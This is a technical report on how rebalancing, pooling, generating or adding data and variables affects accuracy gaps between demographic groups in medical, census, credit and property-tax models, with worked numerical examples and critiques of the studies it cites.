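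To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, they added a penalty during the first training stage that pushed the groups' representations together. Across five divisions of the X-rays, the distance between the representations fell by about 13% and the average slope fell from 0.010 to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty removed the need for a particular mix by removing information the model had been using, so it is useful for testing the hypothesis but is a poor way to reduce a gap between groups.

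Finally, they tried the method on two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images: CheXagent, which learned from images and text, and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, which learned from images alone. In both, the representations differed most by the X-ray's view and the type of scanner, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. As the hypothesis predicts, balancing the fine-tuning data mattered most for the imaging variables. Balancing by view or procedure raised the groups' average accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

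A hospital could do the same with a labelled pilot sample before paying for more records. If the model it plans to use barely separates women from men, recruiting more women should help women little more than recruiting patients of either sex. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse such a finding to avoid investing in data about marginalised groups. They also point out that their groups were coarse, so a comparison of white with non-white patients may show no effect of the mix even if one non-white ethnic group would benefit from more records.

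## Experiments that add data from other sources

A hospital can collect more data on a small group only if it treats enough patients from that group. In eICU, a public database of intensive-care stays at 208 American hospitals, one large hospital recorded 2,529 stays, of which 42 were by Black patients. A developer there who wants several hundred more has to use other hospitals' records, as does one who needs more examples of a rare disease. *The Data Addition Dilemma* notes that the necessary agreements between hospitals and common data formats can take years to plan. Pooling records also brings in patients, equipment and record-keeping that differ from the hospital's own.

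### Sample size against distribution shift

The hospital in the earlier example predicts each patient's length of stay with the average of past stays, which have a variance of 4. Suppose its true average is 5 days, and another hospital with a true average of 5.5 days offers 200 records. The table gives the mean squared error above the noise.

| Own records | Own records alone | With 200 outside records |
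|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The outside records reduce variance but add bias, because they pull the estimate towards 5.5. With 10 records of its own, the hospital gains more from the lower variance than it loses from the bias, but with 100 it loses more than it gains. If the shift is equally large for two groups, the same outside records can therefore help the group with few records and harm the group with many. If the shift is larger for the small group, that group may lose as well.

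In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen trained five kinds of model to predict income from the census records of 4,000 people in South Dakota, then added 12,000 Californians. Accuracy for South Dakotans fell by 2.5 to 3.5 points for four of the five models, and accuracy for the racial group with the lowest accuracy fell by 2.3 to 3.5 points. The gap between groups did not change significantly. The Californian records improved accuracy on a test set drawn from both states, so whether they count as a distribution shift depends on where the model will be used.

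### Choosing hospitals by similarity

Their main experiment predicted 24-hour mortality at the 12 eICU hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each, using 1,500 training patients per hospital and 400 test patients from the target hospital. They compared logistic regression, boosted decision trees and an LSTM (a neural network for sequences). Adding the same outside hospital's records to the training data for logistic regression raised the AUC by 0.08 at one target hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

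To choose among sources, they trained a classifier to tell the target hospital's patients from a candidate's. They used its average probability as a score of how different the hospitals are, ranging from near 0.5 when the classifier can only guess to near 1 when the hospitals are very different. The score works about as well without outcome labels, and a score computed from 100 records correlated at 0.97 with one computed from 2,000, so a developer can calculate it before paying for a full dataset.

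However, the score only weakly predicts the change in a model's AUC when it is moved from one hospital to another. The correlation was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Differences in the hospitals' age, sex and race mix, or in their death rates, did not correlate significantly with that change.

At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the logistic regression's AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of data from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. The next table shows how adding data from the three most similar hospitals changed accuracy across racial groups. The top row is the sum of the other two.

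| | Hospital 443, before | Hospital 443, after | Hospital 199, before | Hospital 199, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-served group | 91.2% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Worst-served group | 58.3% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Gap (points) | 32.9 | 5.0 | 19.8 | 44.8 |

The gap nearly vanished at hospital 443, mostly because the worst-served group did better, but it more than doubled at hospital 199, even though overall AUC improved. Adding data from a mixture of hospitals, instead of from the three most similar ones, widened the gap at hospital 443 to 41.4 points.

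Shen and her co-authors suspect that small samples explain the result at hospital 199, and the patient counts support this. A test set of 400 patients from that hospital contains about seven Black patients, eight in the Other group and usually no Asian patients. With eight patients, two more wrong predictions lower accuracy from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, about 13 of the 400 are in the Other group and two are Asian, so the 25-point gain could come from three patients. Neither result is good evidence of how adding data from similar sources affects small groups.

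### Adding one hospital at a time

Tan and colleagues focused on how added data affects each group. At each of the same 12 hospitals, they trained on 1,000 patients, then added 1,000 from one other hospital at a time, and measured accuracy for White, Black and Other patients. A second experiment added only the members of one group, usually far fewer than 1,000 people. They used the same three kinds of model.

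Usually, data from at least one outside hospital helped more than extra records from the target hospital did. This may be due to chance, because the best of 11 imprecise results tends to beat a single one.

The effects often differed by group. At hospital 458, every outside source raised a logistic regression's accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly all lowered it for the Other group. At hospital 167, every source raised the overall AUC and lowered the AUC for Black patients. Almost any outside data lowered the LSTM's overall accuracy.

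They then tested three rules for choosing a source that would help a particular group:

- choose the source with the most members of that group;
- choose the source where the group's share is highest;
- choose the source whose members of the group most resemble the target hospital's, according to the similarity score.

None of the three rules reliably predicted the change in a group's accuracy, except with the LSTM. For that model, all three were significantly related to accuracy for Black patients but not for any other group.

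Some of this failure must come from the small test sets, which can hide a real relationship. At hospital 338, they include about six Black patients. The experiment shows that a developer cannot rely on the rules at these sample sizes, but not that representation doesn't matter. Adding members of a group from other hospitals also introduces distribution shift between hospitals, unlike adding members in experiments that rebalance a single source.

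The results from MIMIC-IV, where the sources were types of admission, are no clearer. Among Black emergency patients, accuracy fell by 1 point after adding more emergency patients, by 0.5 points after adding elective patients, and by 2.1 points after adding urgent patients. If shift were causing these changes, adding emergency patients should have reduced accuracy the least.

Tan and colleagues found no considerable trade-off between overall and group accuracy on either dataset. Adding a source that helps one group therefore need not hurt the others, but such a source is difficult to find.

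### Mean discrepancy

Tan and colleagues propose looking at outcome rates instead of demographic mix. A group's mean discrepancy is the absolute difference between the share of the group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. Flagged people are the true positives and the false positives, and people with the outcome are the true positives and the false negatives. The true positives cancel, which leaves

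mean discrepancy = |false positives − false negatives| / group size.

The error rate is (false positives + false negatives) / group size. A difference between two counts can't exceed their sum, so the discrepancy can't exceed the error rate, and

accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy.

In the invented hospital at the start of this report, group A has 80 false alarms and 40 misses among 1,000 people, a discrepancy of 4%. Group B has 15 false alarms and 20 misses among 200 people, a discrepancy of 2.5%. Group B has the lower discrepancy but also the lower accuracy, at 82.5% compared with 88% for group A. Although a high discrepancy rules out high accuracy, a group with a low discrepancy can still have low accuracy.

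In the hospital data, discrepancy and accuracy had a strong negative correlation in every group. In the minority groups, sources that reduced the discrepancy also tended to raise accuracy. This is partly because the error rate equals the discrepancy plus twice the smaller of the two kinds of error, false positives and false negatives. When deaths are rare, a model may predict survival for almost everyone. It then makes hardly any false positives, so its discrepancy nearly equals its error rate.

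The resulting rule is to add the source that most reduces the target group's discrepancy. To apply it, the developer has to train a model with each candidate source and compare its predictions with recorded outcomes for that group at the target hospital. With those outcomes, the developer can also compare the models' accuracy directly. The rule would be more useful where only the group's overall outcome rate is known, since that is the only outcome data needed to calculate the discrepancy. In either case, the result should be reported on different patients from those used to choose the source.

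### Recalibrating after adding data

Tan and colleagues also tried recalibration by isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted probability with the observed frequency of the outcome among patients with similar scores and never gives a higher score a lower probability. They fitted it on 200 held-out patients from the same mix of hospitals as the training data. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst outside source.

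| Group | Source | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Best | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| Black | Median | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Black | Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | Best | +6.1 | +8.7 |
| Other | Median | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Other | Worst | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White | Best | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| White | Median | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| White | Worst | −3.4 | +1.2 |

They conclude that combining the two gives the highest best cases on average and better worst cases. The best cases are highest when averaged over the groups, but not for Black patients, and the worst cases are better only for White patients. With recalibration, the worst case fell a further 1.8 points for Black patients, which is within the margin of error, and a further 9.6 points for the Other group, which is well outside it.

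A likely reason is that the same correction was applied to all patients. At most hospitals, most of the 200 patients used to estimate it were White, and some came from the added hospital, so it may fit a small group at the target hospital badly. Recalibration here helped the majority most and put the smallest groups at risk of larger losses.

They also argue that choosing a good source matters more than recalibrating, because the best source without recalibration beat the worst source with it. That comparison is biased towards selection, since a developer doesn't know in advance which source is best.

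### When the source predicts the outcome

Pooling datasets can also teach a model false associations. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on one of four public chest X-ray datasets, then on that dataset plus a second. They tested each model on both hospitals and recorded its lowest accuracy among four groups, the ill and healthy patients at each hospital. Adding the second dataset lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations of datasets and labels (43%), even though the test included patients from the added hospital. With the total number of images held constant, the share was 51%.

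Their explanation is that disease rates differ between sources. Pneumonia appears on 6.8% of the MIMIC images and 1.3% of the NIH images. In the pooled data, an image from MIMIC is about five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from NIH, so a model can improve its average predictions by recognising the hospital. A network given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of an image could tell MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time.

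A model that uses this shortcut does better on ill patients at MIMIC and healthy patients at NIH, and worse on healthy patients at MIMIC and ill patients at NIH. In 37 of the 47 cases of harm, accuracy rose for the patients the shortcut helps and fell for the others.

As a remedy, Compton and colleagues dropped healthy images from the source with less disease until the disease rates matched. The resulting model beat plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases, but it also beat the model trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. Where pooling had already helped, matching the rates made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it threw images away.

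Some of the harm may come from the threshold instead of the shortcut. For pneumonia, the median accuracy in the worst group was 16%, presumably because the models missed most ill patients. Adding a source with little disease lowers predicted probabilities further, so lowering the threshold might recover some of the missed cases.

The study's groups are not demographic, but the shortcut would create a demographic gap wherever hospitals serve different populations. If the hospital with less recorded pneumonia treated most of a region's Hispanic patients, a model that recognised the hospital would miss pneumonia more often in Hispanic patients.

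### Unlabelled records

Hospitals usually hold many unlabelled records, and a hospital that trains on its own records avoids the shift between hospitals. In semi-supervised learning, a model trained on the labelled records guesses labels for the others, and the developer then trains on both. Zhang and colleagues argue that this leaves bias unchanged, lowers variance and raises noise through wrong guesses, so it narrows a gap only if the drop in variance outweighs the harm from the guesses. Under Domingos's definitions, that harm is bias, because wrong training labels pull the main prediction away from the optimal one without making patients' outcomes any less predictable.

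In their test on a bank's marketing records, the gap in error rates between age groups was about 4.5 points at 88.5% accuracy with unlabelled data and a fairness constraint, and 6 points with the constraint alone.

The wrong guesses are not spread evenly. If the first model errs on 5% of group A and 30% of group B, group B gets six times the rate of false labels, and the second model learns from them. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, proved an upper bound on a group's final error that grows with its error under the first model. They measure what a group gains with a benefit ratio:

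(accuracy with unlabelled data − accuracy with few labels) / (accuracy if every record had a label − accuracy with few labels).

If a group's accuracy is 70% with few labels, 72% with unlabelled data and 80% with all the labels, its ratio is 20%, because the unlabelled data provides 2 of the 10 points gained by using all the labels. A negative ratio means that the unlabelled data lowered the group's accuracy.

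Zhu and colleagues applied this to online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, grouped by label and by the race the comment mentions. With 400 labelled comments, the ratios ranged from −14% to 29%, and three of the eight groups lost accuracy. Balancing the labelled and unlabelled comments reduced that to one group. With 800 labelled comments, also balanced, all eight groups gained accuracy, and the ratios ranged from 4% to 25%. Unlabelled data therefore worked better as a supplement to new labels than as a replacement for them.

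### Synthetic records

The other cheap substitute for collecting records is generating them. A developer trains a generative model on real images, then uses it to produce more, such as X-rays of Black women with pneumonia. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues generated equal numbers of images from each group while keeping the original disease rates, and trained classifiers on real and synthetic images together. With a generator and classifier trained on CheXpert, the average AUC on NIH X-rays rose by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. On CheXpert itself, the racial gap shrank by 31.7%.

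For skin conditions, Ktena and colleagues also trained the generator on unlabelled photographs from other countries, which gave it real information about new populations. When one sex supplied at most 100 training cases, the classifier's sensitivity to high-risk conditions was 27.3% higher on American patients and 63.5% higher on Australian ones than that of a model trained without synthetic images. They do not propose the method as a replacement for collecting representative data.

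The most detailed results by group come from Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*. They adapted an image generator to about 68,000 X-rays from MIMIC and used it to produce 565,154 synthetic ones. The synthetic set had 155,870 images of Hispanic patients, compared with 5,521 real ones. They trained one classifier on the synthetic images and then on 66,000 real ones, and compared it with another trained on everyday photographs and then on the same real images.

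The next table gives the results without and with the synthetic images. The AUC gap is the difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups. The underdiagnosis gap is the same difference in the share of patients with a finding whom the model labels as having none.

| Test data and groups | Overall AUC | AUC gap | Underdiagnosis gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, sex and race | 0.772 → 0.798 | 0.149 → 0.149 | 0.260 → 0.210 |
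| MIMIC, sex and age | 0.772 → 0.798 | 0.110 → 0.104 | 0.614 → 0.519 |
| CheXpert, sex and race | 0.700 → 0.732 | 0.051 → 0.038 | 0.123 → 0.099 |
| CheXpert, sex and age | 0.700 → 0.732 | 0.114 → 0.085 | 0.434 → 0.346 |
| NIH, sex and age | 0.661 → 0.726 | 0.210 → 0.168 | 0.349 → 0.269 |
| PadChest, sex and age | 0.721 → 0.781 | 0.295 → 0.315 | 0.603 → 0.490 |

Overall performance improved everywhere, and the underdiagnosis gap narrowed in every row, by 19.3% on average. The AUC gap, however, did not change for race on MIMIC, and it widened on PadChest even though every group there improved. Several margins of error overlap, including those for underdiagnosis by race on MIMIC.

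The source of the improvement is hard to identify because the synthetic images include no new patients. When Moroianu and colleagues mixed synthetic with real images, the AUC on MIMIC barely changed, at 0.770 compared with 0.772. Training on synthetic images first did better, but the comparison model was first trained on everyday photographs, so some of the gain may come from starting with X-rays of any kind. All the synthetic training sets were balanced, so the experiment can't separate the effect of balance from that of volume.

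A generator also has the least real data to learn from for the smallest groups. The generator in this study was trained on only 2,452 real images of Asian patients. A separate classifier checked whether each synthetic image matched the requested sex, race and age, and the researchers discarded 9.4% of the requests after repeated failures, nearly all because the images did not match the requested race. They ended up with about 98,000 synthetic images of Asian patients, compared with about 156,000 for each other group. On MIMIC, Asian women were the only one of eight groups defined by sex and race whose AUC did not improve significantly.

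Other studies of synthetic data have had mixed results. In *FairGen* (2026), synthetic images narrowed a gap between the sexes mainly by raising men's AUC from 0.71 to 0.74, without lowering women's. *MedEqualizer* (2025) compared three patient-record generators trained on MIMIC-III and found that they reproduced demographic groups unevenly. One substantially under-represented White patients who survived, especially older women, while another represented them almost adequately. Developers should count the patients in each group before training on such records.

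*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) proposes using synthetic patients for testing too, since real test sets contain too few people from small groups for stable estimates. A large synthetic test set would shrink the margin of error, but it would measure how a model performs on the generator's version of those patients. If the generator shows a disease in Asian women the way it appears in White women, the test will miss errors that the model makes on real Asian women.

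## Experiments that add variables

Pooled and synthetic records add rows but not columns, so they cannot lower the noise. A new column can lower it if it distinguishes patients whose existing records look the same. Proposition 1 of Chen and colleagues implies that if no columns are added, closing a gap caused by noise makes predictions worse for someone.

### A variable that predicts for one group only

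Suppose a hospital serves two equally large groups, A and B, and based on its records, every patient has the same 30% chance of a disease. The best prediction is "healthy" for everyone, which is wrong for 30% of patients in each group. The hospital then adds a questionnaire that doctors developed with patients from group A. In group A, a quarter of the patients score high, and 90% of the high scorers are ill, compared with 10% of the others. In group B, half of the patients score high, but only 35% of the high scorers are ill, compared with 25% of the others.

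| Error rate | Group A | Group B | Overall | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Questionnaire, model uses group membership | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20 |
| Questionnaire, model ignores group membership | 10% | 45% | 27.5% | 35 |

A model that uses group membership relies on the questionnaire in group A and ignores it in group B. This opens a gap in error between the groups, although neither group is worse off. A model that ignores group membership has to treat all high scorers alike. Across both groups, 53% of them are ill, so the model flags them all, including those in group B, of whom 65% are healthy. Overall accuracy improves, but group B's error rises by half. The extra 15 points come from bias, since the noise in group B has not changed. Adding more patients would not change any row of the table, but adding a variable that predicts well in group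 B could.

Real variables often help groups unequally. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) predicted the incomes of full-time workers in the 50 US states from one census variable at a time: age, education, marital status or householder status. It split the workers by sex or by race, which gave 400 combinations, and compared how far the best model for each group could improve on a common baseline. The ratio between the two groups' possible improvements had a median of 0.80 and ranged from 0.04, where one group could improve 25 times as much as the other, to 3.48. For the splits by race, householder status produced extreme ratios in 86% of states and marital status in 50%.

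Larger sets of variables can give a more even signal across groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) measured the strongest signal that any threshold on a model's score could give in each of two groups. The weaker signal was 87% as strong as the other on the old Adult census data, 83% on COMPAS and 99% on newer census data.

### Finding where to measure more

Chen and colleagues propose a way to choose which people to collect more variables on. The developer divides people into clusters, calculates each group's error rate within every cluster, and looks for clusters where the groups' error rates differ unusually widely. If outcomes in such a cluster vary for reasons that the existing variables do not capture, a new variable may help distinguish members with different outcomes.

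For the income data, they formed each cluster from a single variable, such as whether a value was above or below the average. Executives and managers, who make up 12% of the sample, stood out. The table gives the share of high earners whom the model missed.

| False negative rate | Men | Women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and managers | 15.7% | 41.2% | 25.5 |
| All other occupations | 46.1% | 54.3% | 8.2 |

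Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables explain more of the variation in pay among male managers than among female ones, and that finer job categories could reduce the gap in false negative rates. This is plausible, because one label may cover both a shop manager and a chief executive. But such a gap is not direct evidence of unequal noise. Suppose 60% of male managers and 40% of female managers earned more than $50,000, and nothing else in the data distinguished them. The most accurate model would predict "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. It would miss every high-earning woman and no high-earning man, although the noise would be 40% in both groups. Chen and colleagues' model did not use sex, but other variables can partly stand in for it.

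The women's figures are also imprecise. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women overall, which fits the two rates in the table only if nearly three quarters of those women were managers. The same calculation implies that one quarter of high-earning men were managers.

Hospital notes usually mix several topics, so Chen and colleagues counted each patient towards a topic in proportion to the share of the note about it. A note that is 30% about cancer counts as 0.3 of a cancer patient. They then ranked the topics by how much error rates varied between ethnic groups, which tends to place topics with common errors higher. Cancer ranked among the five most unequal topics, although its highest group error rate was only about two and a half times its lowest. One of the topics ranked least unequal had rates from 0.3% to 3.6%, a twelvefold difference. A developer who compared ratios would therefore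 choose different patients to measure.

They did not test whether the extra variables they recommended for cancer patients would narrow the gap. Their only result on adding variables comes from the book reviews, where more variables lowered the model's error but did not reduce the gap between male and female authors.

### Property assessments with more columns

Smith and colleagues tested new variables on a much larger scale, using sales of single-family homes between 2018 and 2023. They call assessments regressive if cheap homes are assessed at a higher share of their sale price than expensive ones. For example, if a county assesses a $100,000 home at $110,000 and a $1,000,000 home at $900,000, and the tax rate is 1%, the first owner pays 1.1% of the home's price and the second pays 0.9%.

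Smith and colleagues measured regressivity in three ways. The log coefficient is the slope of the line relating the logarithm of assessed value divided by price to the logarithm of price. It is zero when assessments are proportional and negative when they are regressive. In the example it is −0.09. The price-related differential is the average of the homes' ratios of assessed value to price, divided by total assessed value over total price. In the example it is 1.0 divided by 0.92, or 1.09, and assessors treat anything above 1.03 as regressive. The Suits index compares the cumulative shares of assessed value and price as homes get more expensive. By the log coefficient, about 98% of counties had regressive assessments.

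The researchers then ran two experiments. In each county, they trained a model with few variables and a model with more, and tested both on the most recent year of sales.

| | Property experiment | Census experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting variables | Three facts about the home, such as size and age, and the time of sale | The current assessment and the time of sale |
| Added variables | 1 to 12 more facts about the home | Neighbourhood data, such as education, income and unemployment |
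| Type of model | Linear | Random forest |
| Counties | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| Trade-off | 1 | 9 |

Both experiments left out counties with fewer than 100 sales, and the census experiment also left out the 17 states that cap assessment growth.

The near-perfect agreement applies only to counties where both measures changed significantly. In 56% of counties in the property experiment and 85% in the census experiment, the added variables made no clear difference to at least one measure. The trade-offs were small. In Queens, New York, census data cut the average error by 0.9 percentage points and raised the price-related differential by 0.003. Smith and colleagues point out that the single exception in the property experiment may be a false positive.

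### Why accuracy and fairness moved together

Smith and colleagues derive a formula for how a change of model affects the log coefficient. All its terms refer to logarithms of prices, and mean bias is the average prediction minus the average price:

change in log coefficient = (rise in variance of predictions + fall in squared mean bias + fall in mean squared error) / (2 × variance of prices).

The formula follows from two identities. The log coefficient equals the covariance between predictions and prices, divided by the variance of prices, minus 1. The mean squared error equals the variance of predictions, plus the squared mean bias, plus the variance of prices, minus twice that covariance. Solving the second for the covariance and substituting it into the first gives each model's log coefficient. Subtracting one model's coefficient from the other's gives the formula.

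The next table compares three invented models in a county where the variance of log prices is 0.25 and there is no mean bias.

| | Variance of predictions | Mean squared error | Log coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few variables | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| More variables | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| More variables, predictions bunched near the average | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.44 |

The first two models predict the average log price of homes with the same recorded variables. For any such model, the variance of predictions and the mean squared error add up to the variance of log prices, so the log coefficient equals minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of log prices. A variable that lowers the mean squared error must therefore also reduce regressivity. The result in 907 of 908 counties is close to what we would expect from arithmetic alone for sensible models, though the researchers measured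 accuracy mainly by average percentage error.

The last model is more accurate than the first but more regressive. It undervalues expensive homes and overvalues cheap ones, which an overly strong penalty on complexity might cause. The census variables had the opposite effect, tending to spread the predictions out by lowering the assessments of cheap homes and raising those of expensive ones.

Some gains in accuracy have no effect on fairness. If a new variable only reduces the scatter among predictions for homes that sell at the same price, the variance of predictions and the mean squared error fall by the same amount, and the log coefficient does not change. Elzayn and Goldin reach the same conclusion about their sum of miscalibration and imbalance for numeric outcomes.

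### Tax appeals and other limits

Tax appeals show how better information can make assessments less fair. Suppose a county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $1,000,000 home at $1,100,000. The owner of the expensive home appeals and gets a correct assessment, while the other owner does not appeal. The average error falls from 15% to 10%, but the cheaper home's tax per dollar of value goes from 9% higher than the expensive home's to 20% higher. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Like the questionnaire in the hospital example, appeals supply much more information about one group than about the other.

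The researchers also compared neighbourhoods by racial makeup, although regressivity is not itself a gap between protected groups. Adding the census variables, which did not include race, lowered average assessments where more than about 30% of residents were Black and tended to raise them elsewhere. Errors fell throughout, by a slightly larger percentage in mostly Black neighbourhoods. The data do not record who owned each home, so the changes in those neighbourhoods could have applied to homes with non-Black owners.

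The starting points, the county's current assessment and a linear model with three facts about the home, were also weak. Only 16% of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used statistical valuation models. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where an office's accuracy is already close to the best possible.

Finally, the study treats the sale price as the home's true value. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that appraisers value homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods up to 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. A model that predicted prices perfectly would reproduce any such discount. They argue that moving assessments closer to prices would still help owners in those neighbourhoods, who currently pay too much tax.

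Luck in negotiation can also make correct assessments look regressive, as when two identical $300,000 homes sell for $280,000 and $320,000. This affects both the old and new models, so it should largely cancel when the researchers compare them.

### The same measurement error for everyone

A new variable may contain errors, and these errors can leave a gap between groups even if they are equally large for everyone. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang calculate the size of that gap, treating a missing variable as one with infinite error.

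In their worked example, a linear model predicts people's ability from a test score, which equals ability plus a random error with a variance of 1. The larger group makes up two thirds of the population, and its abilities have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The smaller group's abilities have a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. If the model does not use group membership, it underestimates the smaller group's ability by 0.55 on average and overestimates the larger group's by 0.27.

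For one variable with this simple link to the outcome, the gap in mean squared error is

r² × |difference in variance + difference in population share × (difference in means)²|.

The first difference is the smaller group's variance minus the larger group's, and the second is the larger group's share minus the smaller group's. The factor r is the variance of the measurement error divided by the variance of the scores. In the example, the part between the bars is 0.5 + 1/3 × 9 = 3.5, and r is 3/11 with one test. The table below shows the formulas' results for other inputs.

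| Inputs to the model | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| One test | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Average of two tests | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| One test and group membership | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

Even an imperfect test removes most of the gap. Giving everyone the test twice removes most of the remaining gap, because averaging halves the variance of the measurement error. Khani and Liang recommend repeated measurement as a way to estimate the error and correct for it. Using group membership also lowers both groups' errors, but two people with equal ability then receive predictions 1.8 apart if they belong to different groups.

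Khani and Liang tested the theory by reversing the property experiment. They removed variables, or added random errors to them, in data on crime rates in US communities, law students' grades and secondary school pupils' grades. Removing variables widened a gap, in either squared error or average underestimation, in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, whose variables had similar distributions. This suggests that new variables narrow gaps mainly where the groups already differ.

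### Variables that are less reliable for one group

Measurement error often affects some people more than others. Missing entries are one cause, and Wang and colleagues found that erasing entries for one group lowered the best achievable accuracy. In consumer credit, Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to mortgage and property records. They found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default 7% to 9% less well, as measured by the AUC, for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether they defaulted on other loans, such as car loans.

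Blattner and Nelson found that training a separate model for each group or giving disadvantaged groups more weight barely reduced the difference, even in machine learning models with hundreds of credit variables. About half of the difference came from what the credit files contained, including how many loans they covered, how many years they went back and whether they showed past defaults. The rest was concentrated in files without a default. They attribute it partly to differences in how lenders report defaults and partly to some groups' defaults being harder to predict.

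Adding people with equally thin credit files would not add information to anyone's file. The problem can also perpetuate itself, because people whom lenders turn down build up less credit history, which makes their next score less reliable.

To estimate the value of better information, Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender who combines the credit score with other signals. The standard deviation of the error in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would cut the disparities in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people it already made economic sense to lend to. The estimate depends on risks and errors being normally distributed, and it doesn't show how a lender could obtain more precise scores.

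### Ambiguous patients

*Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of adding rows and adding columns to medical data. The method trains a model in stages and at each stage records the probability p that the model gives to a patient's actual outcome. The average of p measures confidence, and the average of p(1 − p) measures how undecided the model was. Patients count as easy if the model was decided and right, hard if it was decided and wrong, and ambiguous otherwise. Ambiguous patients typically have records similar to those of patients with a different outcome.

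Seedat and colleagues found that the share of ambiguous patients rose as they trained on larger portions of a dataset. The share fell as they added variables, starting with those least correlated with the outcome, and it fell most when they added the informative ones. These variables were already in the datasets, so the experiment simulates data collection without its cost or errors.

The experiment does not establish that collecting more examples can make matters worse, as they conclude, because it tracked the share of ambiguous patients, not the error on new ones. Among ten patients, probably no two have similar records, so a flexible model can fit each outcome confidently. Among 10,000, many similar patients have different outcomes, so the larger dataset reveals noise that was already there.

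The shares of easy, hard and ambiguous patients also depend on an arbitrary cut-off. Under the stated rule, a patient can be easy or hard only if the model's uncertainty about them is below the median, so at least half of patients should always be ambiguous. But the paper reports a dataset in which 70% are easy, so the cut-off must have varied between experiments.

Seedat and colleagues tested whether reweighting could make up for missing variables, though they did not compare demographic groups. They applied GDRO, which minimises the error of the worst-served group, with easy, ambiguous and hard patients as the groups. Performance on ambiguous patients rose by at most 0.4 percentage points in three of the four datasets and by 12.6 points in the fourth, which is used to classify the condition of fetuses from heart-rate recordings.

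## Procedures for choosing what data to collect

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many records to buy for each group. In theory, a developer who knows each group's learning curve can calculate the best split, but nobody knows the curves before collecting data. Rolf and colleagues estimated them from a small pilot sample and used the estimates to guide later collection. Several other procedures alternate between collecting records and re-estimating how useful the next ones would be.

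### Buying by learning curve

Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, describe a system that decides how many records to buy from each "slice" of a dataset, such as white women. One round has four steps:

1. Train models on random subsets of the records, and measure their loss on held-out records from each slice.
2. Fit a power law to each slice's losses, with more weight on the larger subsets, whose results are less noisy.
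3. Find the purchase that uses up the budget and minimises the sum of the slices' predicted losses plus a fairness penalty.
4. Buy the records, or only some of them if the full purchase would change the mix of slices too much. Then refit the curves and start again with the remaining money.

For each slice whose predicted loss is above the current average, the penalty is λ × (predicted loss / current average − 1), where the developer chooses λ. Step 4 sets a limit because adding records to one slice can change the loss on others. In a test on face images, adding only photographs of white men lowered the loss for white women but raised it for most other slices.

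Suppose a hospital has 1,600 records from group A and 900 from group B, and the fitted error rates are 4/√n for A and 6/√n for B. The current error rates are then 10% and 20%, which average 15%. A record costs $10 for group A and $30 for group B, and the budget is $21,000. The first $1,000 would lower A's error by 0.30 percentage points or B's by 0.36, so it is better spent on B, even though B's records cost more. The last column of the table assumes that group B makes up 20% of patients.

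| Purchase | Error, A | Error, B | Gap (points) | Average of the two groups | Error over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| 2,100 from A | 6.6% | 20.0% | 13.4 | 13.3% | 9.3% |
| 615 from A, 495 from B | 8.5% | 16.1% | 7.6 | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| 700 from B | 10.0% | 15.0% | 5.0 | 12.5% | 11.0% |

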